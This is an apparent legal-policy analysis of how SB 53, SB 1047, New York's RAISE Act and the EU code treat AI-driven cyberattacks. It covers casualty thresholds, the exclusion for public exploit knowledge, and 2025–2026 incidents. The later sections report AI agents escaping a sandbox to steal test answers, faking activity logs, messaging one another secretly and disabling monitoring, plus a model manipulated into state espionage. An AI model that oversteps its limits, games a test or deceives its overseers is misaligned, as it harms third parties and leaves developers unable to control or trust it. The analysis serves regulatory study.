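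According to Paubox, which sells secure email to health care providers, an earlier version of the study estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That is an average of less than one death for each of the 74 attacks. The true figure is probably higher, because the published effect is larger and the study left out younger patients and people in private Medicare plans. Even if the total were twice as high, the average would be below two deaths per attack.

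SB 53's threshold is 51 deaths from one incident, roughly the number of Medicare patients killed by six years of cyberattacks on American hospitals. The largest attack in the working paper affected 22 hospitals, which implies six to nine deaths at the average rate per hospital. At that rate, reaching 51 deaths would take an attack on about 125 to 200 hospitals at once.

This calculation may overstate the number of hospitals needed, because it leaves out serious injuries and is based on attacks in which patients could usually go elsewhere. The researchers found that neighbouring hospitals absorbed nearly all the emergency patients whom attacked hospitals turned away, without a detectable rise in their own death rates. If an attack shut down every hospital in a region, patients would have to travel much further, and deaths per hospital would probably rise.

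### Synnovis and Düsseldorf

On 3 June 2024 the Qilin gang attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly. About a year later, the trust that runs the hospital said its investigation had found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result" caused by the attack. The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS* (2025) reported that the trust wouldn't disclose the other factors, citing patient confidentiality.

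BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) cites a Health Service Journal count of nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patients' care suffered in 170 of them, including one case of severe harm and 14 of moderate harm. Even if every moderate case counted as a serious injury, the attack would have killed or seriously injured at most 16 people, including the patient who died. That is less than a third of the number SB 53 requires.

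On 11 September 2020, Düsseldorf's university hospital, disabled by ransomware, could not admit a woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. An ambulance took her to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away, and she died shortly after arriving, according to CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*. German prosecutors investigated her death as a possible negligent homicide.

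News reports described a woman who died after a ransomware attack on a Dusseldorf hospital as the first person killed by ransomware, but investigators could not show that she would have lived much longer without the attack. Schneier on Security's *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (2020) quotes an expert who said that prosecutors need only prove that a victim died earlier because of the hack, "even if it's only a few hours", but that this is never easy to prove.

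Other people's decisions can also contribute to a death. SecureWorld (2024) describes a lawsuit over a baby who died after being born at an American hospital during a ransomware attack. The family blamed the hospital's negligence, and a doctor had texted a colleague asking why nobody had notified her. The hospital denied responsibility and the parties settled, so no court decided how much the attack had contributed.

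### Applying "materially contribute"

SB 53's "materially contribute" test is fairly easy to apply to deaths like the one at King's College Hospital, because a long wait for a blood test could contribute materially even if the patient was already very ill. The wording is arguably stricter for the two kinds of incident that require only one victim. A loss of control counts only if it is "causing" death or injury, and a theft of weights counts only if it "results in" death or injury.

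Proving more than 50 such deaths is harder. In the Medicare study, the attack accounted for at most about one in four of the deaths among patients who were in hospital when it began. An expert could therefore be confident that an attack had killed people, but could not say that any particular patient would probably have survived without it.

Suppose an unsupervised model disables a records system that 200 hospitals share, and economists later estimate that the outage caused 60 extra deaths. If their estimate is as uncertain as the one in the Medicare study, the true number could be from about 20 to 100. On a simple reading of the statistics, the chance that more than 50 people died is about two in three. The attorney general could argue that this is enough, since a civil case requires only proof that the threshold was more likely than not met. The developer would reply that the act refers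 to the death of "people", and that the state can't identify anyone who died because of the outage. No court seems to have decided whether a statistical estimate is enough under these laws.

This problem matters much less before a model's release. A developer assessing catastrophic risk has to forecast harm, and estimates of extra deaths are well suited to that. The developer doesn't need to know which patients would die.

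The single-incident rule applies to deaths as well as money. One attack on a system that many hospitals share could count as one incident even if the deaths were spread over several weeks, but a year of separate attacks on hospitals probably couldn't.

Some deaths may come long after the intrusion. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that Vanderbilt University researchers had compared more than 3,000 hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered data breaches. They found as many as 36 additional deaths a year per 10,000 heart attacks after a breach, and suggested that hospitals' efforts to tighten security might be responsible. If a new login procedure slows a doctor down a year after an attack, it would be hard to argue that a resulting death arose from the attack. The study is also less direct evidence about cyberattacks, because the breaches hospitals report include lost laptops.

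### Power, water and industrial plants

In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave an attack on critical infrastructure "such as power grids" as its main example of a large cyberattack. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for up to six hours, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Neither attack is known to have killed anyone, partly because engineers restored the supply by hand.

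Attacks on industrial plants have come closer to causing deaths directly. In 2017, hackers tampered with the safety controllers meant to prevent explosions and gas leaks at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down and nobody was hurt. In 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, said an intruder had raised the level of lye in the town's water treatment system more than a hundredfold. An operator reversed the change before it could harm anyone. The FBI later could not confirm that an outsider was responsible.

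Longer blackouts with other causes have killed many more people. Epidemiologists estimated that the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas cut power to millions of homes for days, and the state's health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, mostly from the cold. Some of those people would have died even with the power on, but judging by these figures, a cyberattack that kept a large city without power for several freezing days would probably cause more than 50 deaths.

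An attacker would have to keep engineers from restoring power for much longer than the hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine did. A model might help by continuing to attack many substations at once while engineers repaired them. But no attack has shown that a model can do this.

### Which attacks could pass 50

The table assumes that a model carries out each attack without meaningful human supervision.

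| Attack | Evidence on deaths and injuries | More than 50 in a single incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware at one hospital | Less than one extra death on average | Almost certainly not |
| Ransomware at a city's blood-testing company | Synnovis: one linked death and 15 cases of moderate or severe harm | Not on that record |
| One attack on a system that hundreds of hospitals share | Dozens of deaths, if the Medicare estimates scale up | Possibly, but only a statistical estimate could show it |
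| Separate attacks on hospitals over a year | Dozens of deaths, if there were enough attacks | Probably not, because they would be separate incidents |
| Blackout of a large city for a day or more | About 90 extra deaths in New York in 2003 | Yes, if engineers can't restore power quickly |
| Release of toxic gas from a plant, or poisoned water | No known mass deaths from a cyberattack | Yes, if safety systems and operators fail |

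Toxic gas from a chemical plant would be the easiest case to prove, because the victims would fall ill close together and doctors could identify the cause. Attacks on hospitals are a much more common danger, but they are unlikely to meet a threshold that requires dozens of victims from one incident. The EU code would require a developer to file a first report within ten days of learning that its model had been involved in a single death, but at King's College Hospital the link between a cyberattack and a patient's death took about a year to become public.

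For reporting, disrupted care would be a more practical measure than deaths. A hospital knows on the first day that it is turning ambulances away, and the developer could learn this from the news. Researchers have already counted such disruption across the United States, finding that 166 of the 374 ransomware attacks they identified on health care providers between 2016 and 2021 disrupted care, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

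## When is knowledge of an exploit already public?

SB 1047, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act all exclude attacks in which the model only provided information that anyone could already find, even if the attack passes every damage and casualty threshold. This exclusion is easy to apply to a textbook but harder to apply to hacking, because the announcement of a flaw may be public while a program that exploits it is not.

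### The wording compared

| Text | What must already be public | Public to whom | Which sources count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The information | "an ordinary person", reasonably | Any except a model within the bill's scope or its derivatives |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | The information, "in a substantially similar form" | Not specified | Any except a foundation model |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | No exclusion | | |
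| EU code | No exclusion | | |

The first row comes from the LegiPlex copy of SB 1047 and the second from AGORA's copy of SB 53. The New York State Legislature's amending bill, *A. 9449*, uses California's wording unchanged.

Under SB 1047, a developer could have argued that an exploit was already public by pointing to a smaller chatbot, below the bill's thresholds, that gave the same answer. As small models improved, more hacking knowledge would have counted as public. SB 53 prevents this by ruling out every foundation model as a source. But if someone posts an exploit that a model wrote, the website is arguably a source other than a model, so a developer could cite it to excuse a later model that produces the same exploit.

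Law firms have summarised the New York exclusion differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) keeps the condition that the information be public in a similar form. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* shortens the exclusion to information that is "otherwise publicly accessible". A developer relying on the shorter version might think the exclusion covers everything a model can build from a flaw once there is a public notice about it.

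The EU code makes public knowledge part of the risk estimate. Developers that sign it must gather what Samwald and colleagues call "model-independent information", for example through web searches, literature reviews and studies of what other models on the market can do. If a hacking technique is already widely published, a model that explains it does little to lower the barriers for attackers, and the developer can say so in its report to the AI Office. But it can't leave cyber offence out of the assessment for that reason. The closest the code comes to an exclusion is that a developer needn't protect a model against theft if a more capable one is free to download.

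### Four forms of exploit knowledge

Suppose many of California's electricity substations use the same make of controller, and a saboteur wants to exploit a flaw in it to black out a city. Public knowledge of the flaw could take four forms.

The controller's maker might have published a notice. Such notices list the product, the affected versions, the severity of the flaw and the update owners should install. They seldom include instructions for exploiting the flaw.

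A researcher might also have posted proof-of-concept code, a short program that shows the flaw is real. It often does something harmless and may work on only one version of the product.

A finished tool works reliably on many versions of the target software and comes with instructions. Security testers use such tools every day, and many are free.

Finally, the flaw may be one that nobody has reported. The maker doesn't know about it, so no update exists.

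| What is public | What the model gives the saboteur | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A notice | An explanation of the notice | Yes |
| A notice | A working exploit | Probably not |
| Proof-of-concept code | The same code | Yes |
| Proof-of-concept code | A version that works on a particular utility's controllers | Unclear; probably not if the changes took real skill |
| A finished tool | Directions to the tool and its manual | Yes |
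| Nothing | The flaw and a way to use it | No |

It is harder to judge whether a finished tool is already public if criminals sell it. A program that anyone can buy is probably "publicly accessible", as a textbook is, but one sold on a forum that admits only known criminals probably isn't, and under SB 1047's test an ordinary person couldn't reasonably have got it.

A developer could argue that even an unreported flaw was already public if the controller runs on open-source software, because anyone can read the code that contains it. Accepting this argument would make the exclusion almost limitless, because a model could turn any public program into a set of attacks. The wording of both laws is also against it, because source code is not in a similar form to a description of its weak point, and an ordinary person can't find the weak point by reading the code.

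None of the texts specifies when the information must have been public. A flaw might be unreported when the developer assesses its model in January, appear in a notice in March and be used to black out the city in June. SB 53 concerns foreseeable risk, so the natural date for planning is the date of the assessment. For a report after the attack, a court might instead use the date the model gave its answer.

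### Is an exploit "substantially similar" to the notice it came from?

A developer would say that knowledge of the exploit was already public. The notice and the exploit concern the same flaw, and a skilled engineer could work out the exploit from the notice by comparing the controller's software before and after the update. On this view, the model saved the saboteur some work but gave him no secret information.

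The better reading is that a public notice of a flaw doesn't make an exploit for it public. The notice tells owners to install an update, while the exploit gets an intruder into a substation, and the word "form" suggests that this difference counts. The legislative history supports this reading. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection paraphrased the exclusion as covering information "in substantially the same form as a publicly available source", which is stricter than "similar". The committee also based its case for the law on models doing more than search engines do. If a model's output counted as similar to the public information it was assembled from, the law wouldn't cover the danger the committee had described.

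In patent law, an invention isn't new if someone has already disclosed it. Under a separate rule, it may be too obvious to patent if a skilled person could easily have worked it out from what was disclosed. SB 53's exclusion resembles the first rule because it covers what is already available in much the same form, but it has no counterpart to the second. It therefore doesn't cover an exploit that nobody has published, even if any competent engineer could have written it from the notice.

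This reasoning becomes uncertain for proof-of-concept code. If the model only changes the name of the target, its program is plainly similar to the public one. If it makes unreliable code work on a different version of the controller, the two programs may share most of their lines but differ in the part that makes the attack work. A court could count matching lines, or it could ask whether someone with only the public code could have caused the blackout with about as much effort. The second method fits the purpose of the law better, but it requires evidence about skill and time that the text doesn't mention.

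### Who is "an ordinary person"?

SB 1047 didn't define "ordinary person". The term could mean a member of the public with a search engine or an ordinary programmer. The first is the natural reading, since patent law has a well-known phrase for the specialist, "person having ordinary skill in the art", and the drafters didn't use it.

SB 1047's test for public information depends on whether an ordinary person can get the information, not on whether they can use it. An ordinary person can download proof-of-concept code for a substation controller in a minute without understanding it, so the code would be public under SB 1047 even if a saboteur could do nothing with it. The model's help in explaining the code and making it work would be a separate question, and the developer would have to show that this help was also within an ordinary person's reach.

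The word "reasonably" would exclude some information that is only technically public, such as the contents of an unrecorded conference talk. SB 53 uses neither word. A developer in California can therefore rely on a source that only specialists would know to look for, as long as it is open to the public and contains much the same information.

The laws don't specify who has to prove whether knowledge of an exploit was already public. Courts usually expect the party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies, so a developer would be wise to record its searches for published exploits. Before release, it could sort the flaws its model exploited in tests by whether an exploit had already been published.

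### Information and conduct

SB 53's exclusion covers "information that a frontier model outputs", while its cyberattack item covers only what a model does without human supervision. Helping a human attacker already falls outside that item, so the exclusion has almost no effect on cyberattacks.

A developer could try to extend the exclusion to attacks that a model carries out itself. A language model acts by producing text, which other software then runs as commands. If an unsupervised model blacked out the city with a tool that anyone can download, the developer might argue that the risk came from information the model output, and that the information was public.

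This argument should fail. The blackout comes from using the tool against a substation, whether or not the tool is already public. The model's commands would also include unpublished details of the utility's network. And since many attacks rely on known flaws, the argument would limit the cyber item to little more than attacks that use unreported flaws. Courts generally avoid a reading that leaves part of a law with so little effect.

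The exclusion for public information mattered far more in SB 1047, which also covered attacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave "precise instructions". Instructions are information, so the exclusion determined which ones counted. A step-by-step guide to a published tool would not have counted against the developer, but a guide to an unreported flaw would have. Most real plans would have mixed the two. For example, a model might give a saboteur a public exploit along with unpublished advice on the order in which to attack substations. The bill excluded harms "caused or materially enabled by" public information, but didn't specify whether the exclusion still applied when unpublished information had also enabled the harm.

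The June 2025 RAISE Act addressed the question differently. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a harm inflicted by a person counted only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it. If that person could have got the same help from a library, the developer would have had a good argument that its model wasn't a substantial factor.

California legislators added the exclusion for public information in the same September 2025 amendments that deleted the word "assist". Either change would have answered much of the complaint that ordinary software already helps criminals. If California restores "assist", the exclusion would become important for cyberattacks, because it would distinguish a model that repeats a manual from one that writes new attacks.

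The FRONTIER Act's July text combines the two ideas in one phrase, "assistance that is not publicly available". That wording is awkward on its own because a chatbot that anyone can use is itself publicly available. SB 53 avoids the problem by referring to "a source other than a foundation model".

### How much models add to public knowledge

In 2024, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. It exploited 87 percent of them when given their public descriptions and 7 percent without. At that time the model could often turn a description into an attack but could rarely find the flaw itself. Critics replied that exploits for many of the flaws were already online and that the agent could search the web, so some of its successes may have been retrieval. The exclusion depends on the difference between retrieving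 an exploit and writing one, and the experiment couldn't separate the two.

By 2026 models were finding flaws without a published notice to start from, as in Mozilla's work on Firefox with Mythos and the Linux results reported that November. If the Linux results are working exploits, they are more relevant to these laws, because many flaws are of no use to an attacker. Both sets of results come from companies with a stake in them, and neither shows what people using ordinary tools would have found in the same time.

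That last gap matters less for the exclusion than for the wider argument about marginal risk, because a flaw that a good researcher could find next month is still not public today. So, given the 2026 results, much of what the strongest models can produce about software falls outside the exclusion, even if sceptics are right that skilled people could have produced it too.

Once the maker publishes a fix, the flaw appears in a notice, and often in proof-of-concept code soon afterwards, so the exclusion covers a model that repeats this material. But attackers also learn of the flaw from the notice, and many substations won't have installed the update. The developer's legal exposure therefore falls just as the information becomes most useful to a saboteur.

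### Should the laws keep the exclusion?

The strongest reason to keep the exemption for public information is that governments shouldn't hold a company responsible for repeating what anyone can read in a library. American courts have treated computer code as speech for more than two decades, while allowing some regulation of what code does. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted the program's function. A law that covered a model's summary of a public notice would be much harder to defend than one that covered a working exploit.

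A second reason to exclude public knowledge is to protect research. The people who run substations need to read notices, test proof-of-concept code and teach new staff what it does. Without an exclusion, a law that counted help to attackers would push developers to make their models refuse these requests, as models already do too often with legitimate security work.

The case against exempting publicly available information is that attackers seldom lacked information. Most hacking techniques are in manuals, and the scarce skill is choosing among them, adapting them to a target and trying something else when they fail. Anthropic said that the state-sponsored spies who used Claude in 2025 relied mainly on open-source tools, with little custom malware. A court that checked each piece of Claude's help separately might have found nearly all of it in public sources, even though most groups would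 have needed many more people to run the campaign without Claude.

This is a good objection to a loose reading of the exclusion, but a poor reason to delete it. Legislators could add that information isn't public merely because its parts are, or because a skilled person could have worked it out. The exclusion would then still cover a model that explained the controller notice, but not one that wrote the exploit or planned the blackout. SB 53 has little need for this clarification while its cyber item covers only what models do unsupervised, but it would need it if the legislature again counted help to human attackers.

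## Would the AI intrusions of 2025 and 2026 have counted?

Four real intrusions can be checked against these definitions, two involving Anthropic's models and two involving OpenAI's. None is known to have injured anyone or to have cost anything near $1 billion, so none was a catastrophe under the American laws. It is less clear whether the developers had to report them, or whether they must now plan for something worse.

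### The four cases

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude for spying. Human operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and approved the main steps. Claude did most of the work in between, and the group got into a small number of the targets. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, closed the accounts, warned victims and informed the authorities. Its report does not include a figure for the losses.

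The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no human attacker. OpenAI (2026) said that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype were taking a test of hacking skill, with the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents got out of the sandbox, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and took them from its live database. Along the way, they used exposed login details to access four accounts on other services.

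The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

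OpenAI and the state differ on how the company found out about the incident. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally. The state alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff saw something odd without knowing what it was. The difference would matter for reporting under SB 53, because the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident.

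On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during evaluations, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations were misconfigured and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's testers had started the models, but apparently nobody intended them to attack real targets.

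The last and least documented of the four cases concerns Australian government websites, including the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on these sites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In the opening of its complaint, the state also lists "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information" among the targets of OpenAI's agents. The state says that OpenAI and outsiders identified these intrusions only after the attack on Hugging Face. No court has tested these allegations yet.

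### The laws applied to each case

| Test | GTG-1002, 2025 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Australian websites, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did SB 53 cover the developer? | Not yet in force | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was it a cyberattack? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Did the model act without meaningful human oversight? | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property losses? | No | No | No | None known |
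| Reportable under SB 53? | No, even if the law had been in force | Only as deception, which is arguable | Only if the models deceived Anthropic | Only if the models deceived OpenAI |
| Reportable under the EU code? | Probably | Yes, if the AI Act covers internal tests | Same | Unclear |
| Critical harm under SB 1047? | No | No | No | None known |
| Reportable under SB 1047? | Doubtful | Probably | Probably | Probably |

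Anthropic and OpenAI almost certainly count as large frontier developers. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a model can qualify whether or not it has been released. The law took effect in January 2026, too late to cover the spying campaign. New York's and Illinois's laws don't start until January 2027, so SB 53 was the only state law that could have applied to the other three cases.

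The Hugging Face intrusion easily fits the word "cyberattack", because the agents used stolen credentials to enter a company's live systems. Anthropic's case is slightly harder, since its models may have been carrying out a test that their developer had approved. But the three organisations hadn't agreed to be targets, and Anthropic couldn't agree on their behalf. The Australian case depends on how the models reached the data. Most people would call it an attack if the models got past a login page, but a court might hesitate to call it one if a website had left private files open to anyone who guessed the address.

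OpenAI has more or less conceded that the agents acted autonomously in the Hugging Face attack. It called the attack evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's staff did set the agents a hacking task, but asking for a test of skill in a sandbox isn't supervising a break-in elsewhere. The spying campaign is the borderline case, because its operators approved only a handful of decisions, but those included whether to go ahead.

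The spying campaign also shows a gap in SB 53's deception category, which covers only deception by a model against its developer. The operators got Claude's help by lying to it, and so to Anthropic, about who they were, but a customer's lie would not have made the campaign reportable.

Under the EU code, a developer has to report a serious cybersecurity breach that its model led to, directly or indirectly, whoever was in charge. That fits the spying campaign well. Anthropic had signed the code, but the AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models into line if they were on the market before 2 August 2025. Anthropic detected the campaign only about six weeks after that date, so the Claude model involved may have had this extra time. For the three cases of 2026, it is unclear whether the act covers a model that escapes from a test. The European official who argued that it could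 was speaking of tests that affect the EU market, and a break-in at an Australian website has no obvious effect there.

### Hugging Face and SB 53's four kinds of incident

The first kind is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that results in death or injury. Nobody has alleged that anyone took the weights of either OpenAI model, and nobody was hurt. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm to Hugging Face as limited, and investigating the break-in and repairing the damage would have to cost an enormous amount to reach $1 billion.

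The third is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI later told the state that it had lost control, but the attack does not qualify because it killed or injured no one.

That leaves deception, which requires no harm. Arnold and Llerena break it into three elements, and an event has to satisfy all of them.

The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might have done so, since the agents had bypassed their developer's restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they thought the agents might instead have just been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August the research group METR reported that they had. According to Mission Local, the agents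 left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is deception on almost any definition, so this element now looks fairly well established.

The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to exclude tests like OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the words better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on a set task. OpenAI could reply that it had asked for complex attacks and that attackers use deception. That might explain deceiving the test's target, but not faking the records that OpenAI's own staff rely on.

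Finally, the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest element to satisfy, because stealing test answers is far less harmful than causing mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. They also noted that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential consequences of its actions, so a loose reading would make the element nearly meaningless. The argument that the element is satisfied is stronger now than it was in July. The relevant catastrophe is a very costly, unsupervised cyberattack, and hundreds of agents had just spent two and a half days attacking a company together while their developer failed to stop them. The act doesn't specify a baseline for the increase in risk. If the baseline is what OpenAI believed about its models in June, the increase was probably material.

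A later disclosure may fit this category better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's complaint cited OpenAI's early October report that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were apparently being used for work rather than tested, so the exclusion for evaluations would be less of an obstacle. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the discovery demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

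### What the state concluded

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, testified at an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

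The spokesperson's explanation would suit a break-in at an AI company better than a break-in by the company's models, and the act names break-ins by models as a danger. Snow's conclusion was reasonable given the facts available that day, but it came about two weeks before METR's report on the faked logs. Mission Local's account of the hearing doesn't mention the deception category. The agency's view doesn't bind anyone else. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report, and a court would then interpret the act for itself.

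Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the act's thresholds when legislators passed it. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Mission Local also reports that SB 53 did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, or the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents in May, which Reuters uncovered in September.

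### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the attack because it offered "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". In July he was still defending SB 53, telling KQED that he and Governor Newsom had worked hard to produce a meaningful bill that the governor would sign.

His claim is wrong if he means the attack was a critical harm. The attack caused no mass casualties and nothing close to $500 million in damage, and a website that hosts AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. His claim is probably right about incident reports. SB 1047 listed four ways an incident could raise the risk of critical harm, and the attack fits at least two of them, because the agents did something no user had requested and OpenAI's technical controls failed badly.

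The attack must also have "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. The better view is that it did, because a skilled hacking system is more dangerous outside its sandbox than inside it. For two and a half days, hundreds of agents could reach any computer on the internet, and OpenAI wasn't in a position to stop them. A developer could argue that the attack only revealed an existing risk, since the models were just as good at hacking the day before. The sandbox argument would probably also cover Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations and the Australian case. It is weaker for the spying campaign, because Claude did what its users requested and Anthropic's controls eventually caught them.

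SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would have made little difference to the news about Hugging Face. According to its technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it went public the next day. The bill could have helped more with earlier incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several occasions on which OpenAI missed or failed to act on signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. Some of those escapes might have been reportable under the bill. If OpenAI had recognised and reported them, the attorney general would have known about the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face.

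SB 1047's ban on using dangerous models would not clearly have stopped the test either. It exempted use exclusively related to training or "reasonable evaluation", and a test of hacking skill is an evaluation. The attorney general would have had to argue that testing these models without safeguards, in a sandbox with exploitable flaws, was unreasonable. The bill's kill switch would have been of limited use until someone at OpenAI realised that the agents had escaped.

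Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that under SB 1047, California could have started setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent losses of control. The voluntary investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research shows why mandatory audits might have helped. OpenAI limited it to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to check whether the developer, including its safeguards, complied with the law. It is impossible to know whether a yearly audit would have found the flaw in the sandbox in time.

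### A risk that a developer must still plan for

An intrusion that does little harm may not be reportable, because reporting duties depend mostly on what happened. It can still be strong evidence that a developer has to plan for a catastrophic risk, because that duty depends on what could foreseeably happen next.

The losses were limited because the agents attacked Hugging Face, which they guessed stored the solutions to their test. If they had guessed that a payments company held the solutions, they would presumably have attacked it in the same way, their developer would have noticed no sooner, and the loss could have been far greater. A developer that plans only for losses as large as the last one is relying on agents to choose targets where an attack causes limited losses.

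OpenAI's statements make it hard to call such an attack unforeseeable. In a July post, the company said it expected incidents like this to become "more commonplace", and that the attack implied that abilities measured in tests carry over to real systems. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company later found that the agents' behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, and that this was a failure of alignment (getting models to do what their developer intends) as much as of security. A stronger sandbox would therefore address only part of the problem.

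Under SB 53, this evidence should appear in the summaries of internal-use risk that OpenAI sends the state. The Office of Emergency Services could say that the Hugging Face attack wasn't a reportable incident and still expect the next summary to address it. The evidence should also affect how OpenAI applies its own Preparedness Framework. The company said it would take the results of its review to its Safety Advisory Group under that framework once the review was complete.

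A developer could still conclude in good faith that the risk is not "material". Stealing test answers doesn't prove that a model could do $1 billion of damage to property, and well-defended targets might have stopped the agents. But after the Hugging Face intrusion, the developer and its competitors would need a better reason than the absence of past losses. The competitors have now read detailed accounts of how the agents escaped, so a company whose models hack about as well can't easily claim that nobody could have anticipated a similar attack.

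The spying campaign is less directly relevant to planning. People supervised it, which may take it outside SB 53's definition, but a less careful customer could probably let a model that can do 80 to 90 percent of such an operation run unsupervised. In Anthropic's evaluations, a mistake in setting up a test was enough to put real organisations within the model's reach, which points to a risk in the developer's own procedures.

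### The law that California used instead

Other laws have no minimum loss. On 4 August 2026 a group of state attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, "including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that deliberately did the same thing would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though that statute fits deliberate intruders better than a company whose test went wrong.

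California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first suit by a state specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. Rijo's *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (2026) reports two causes of action in the complaint, and neither is under SB 53.

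One claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Because this claim concerns what OpenAI said and how it ran its business, the state doesn't have to show that the agents acted without supervision in SB 53's sense or that a misleading promise caused a large loss.

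The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to everyone with a computer on the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. In 2017 a California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. That may explain why the state stresses in its complaint that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous". Applying public nuisance to an AI company's internal experiments would be new.

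Both claims allow for a court order, which SB 53 doesn't. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation, whereas Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. That would be $200,000 if a court counted one violation for each of 80 escapes, but courts can count in other ways, such as by the number of misleading messages a company sent. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, under a law with a similar maximum per violation.

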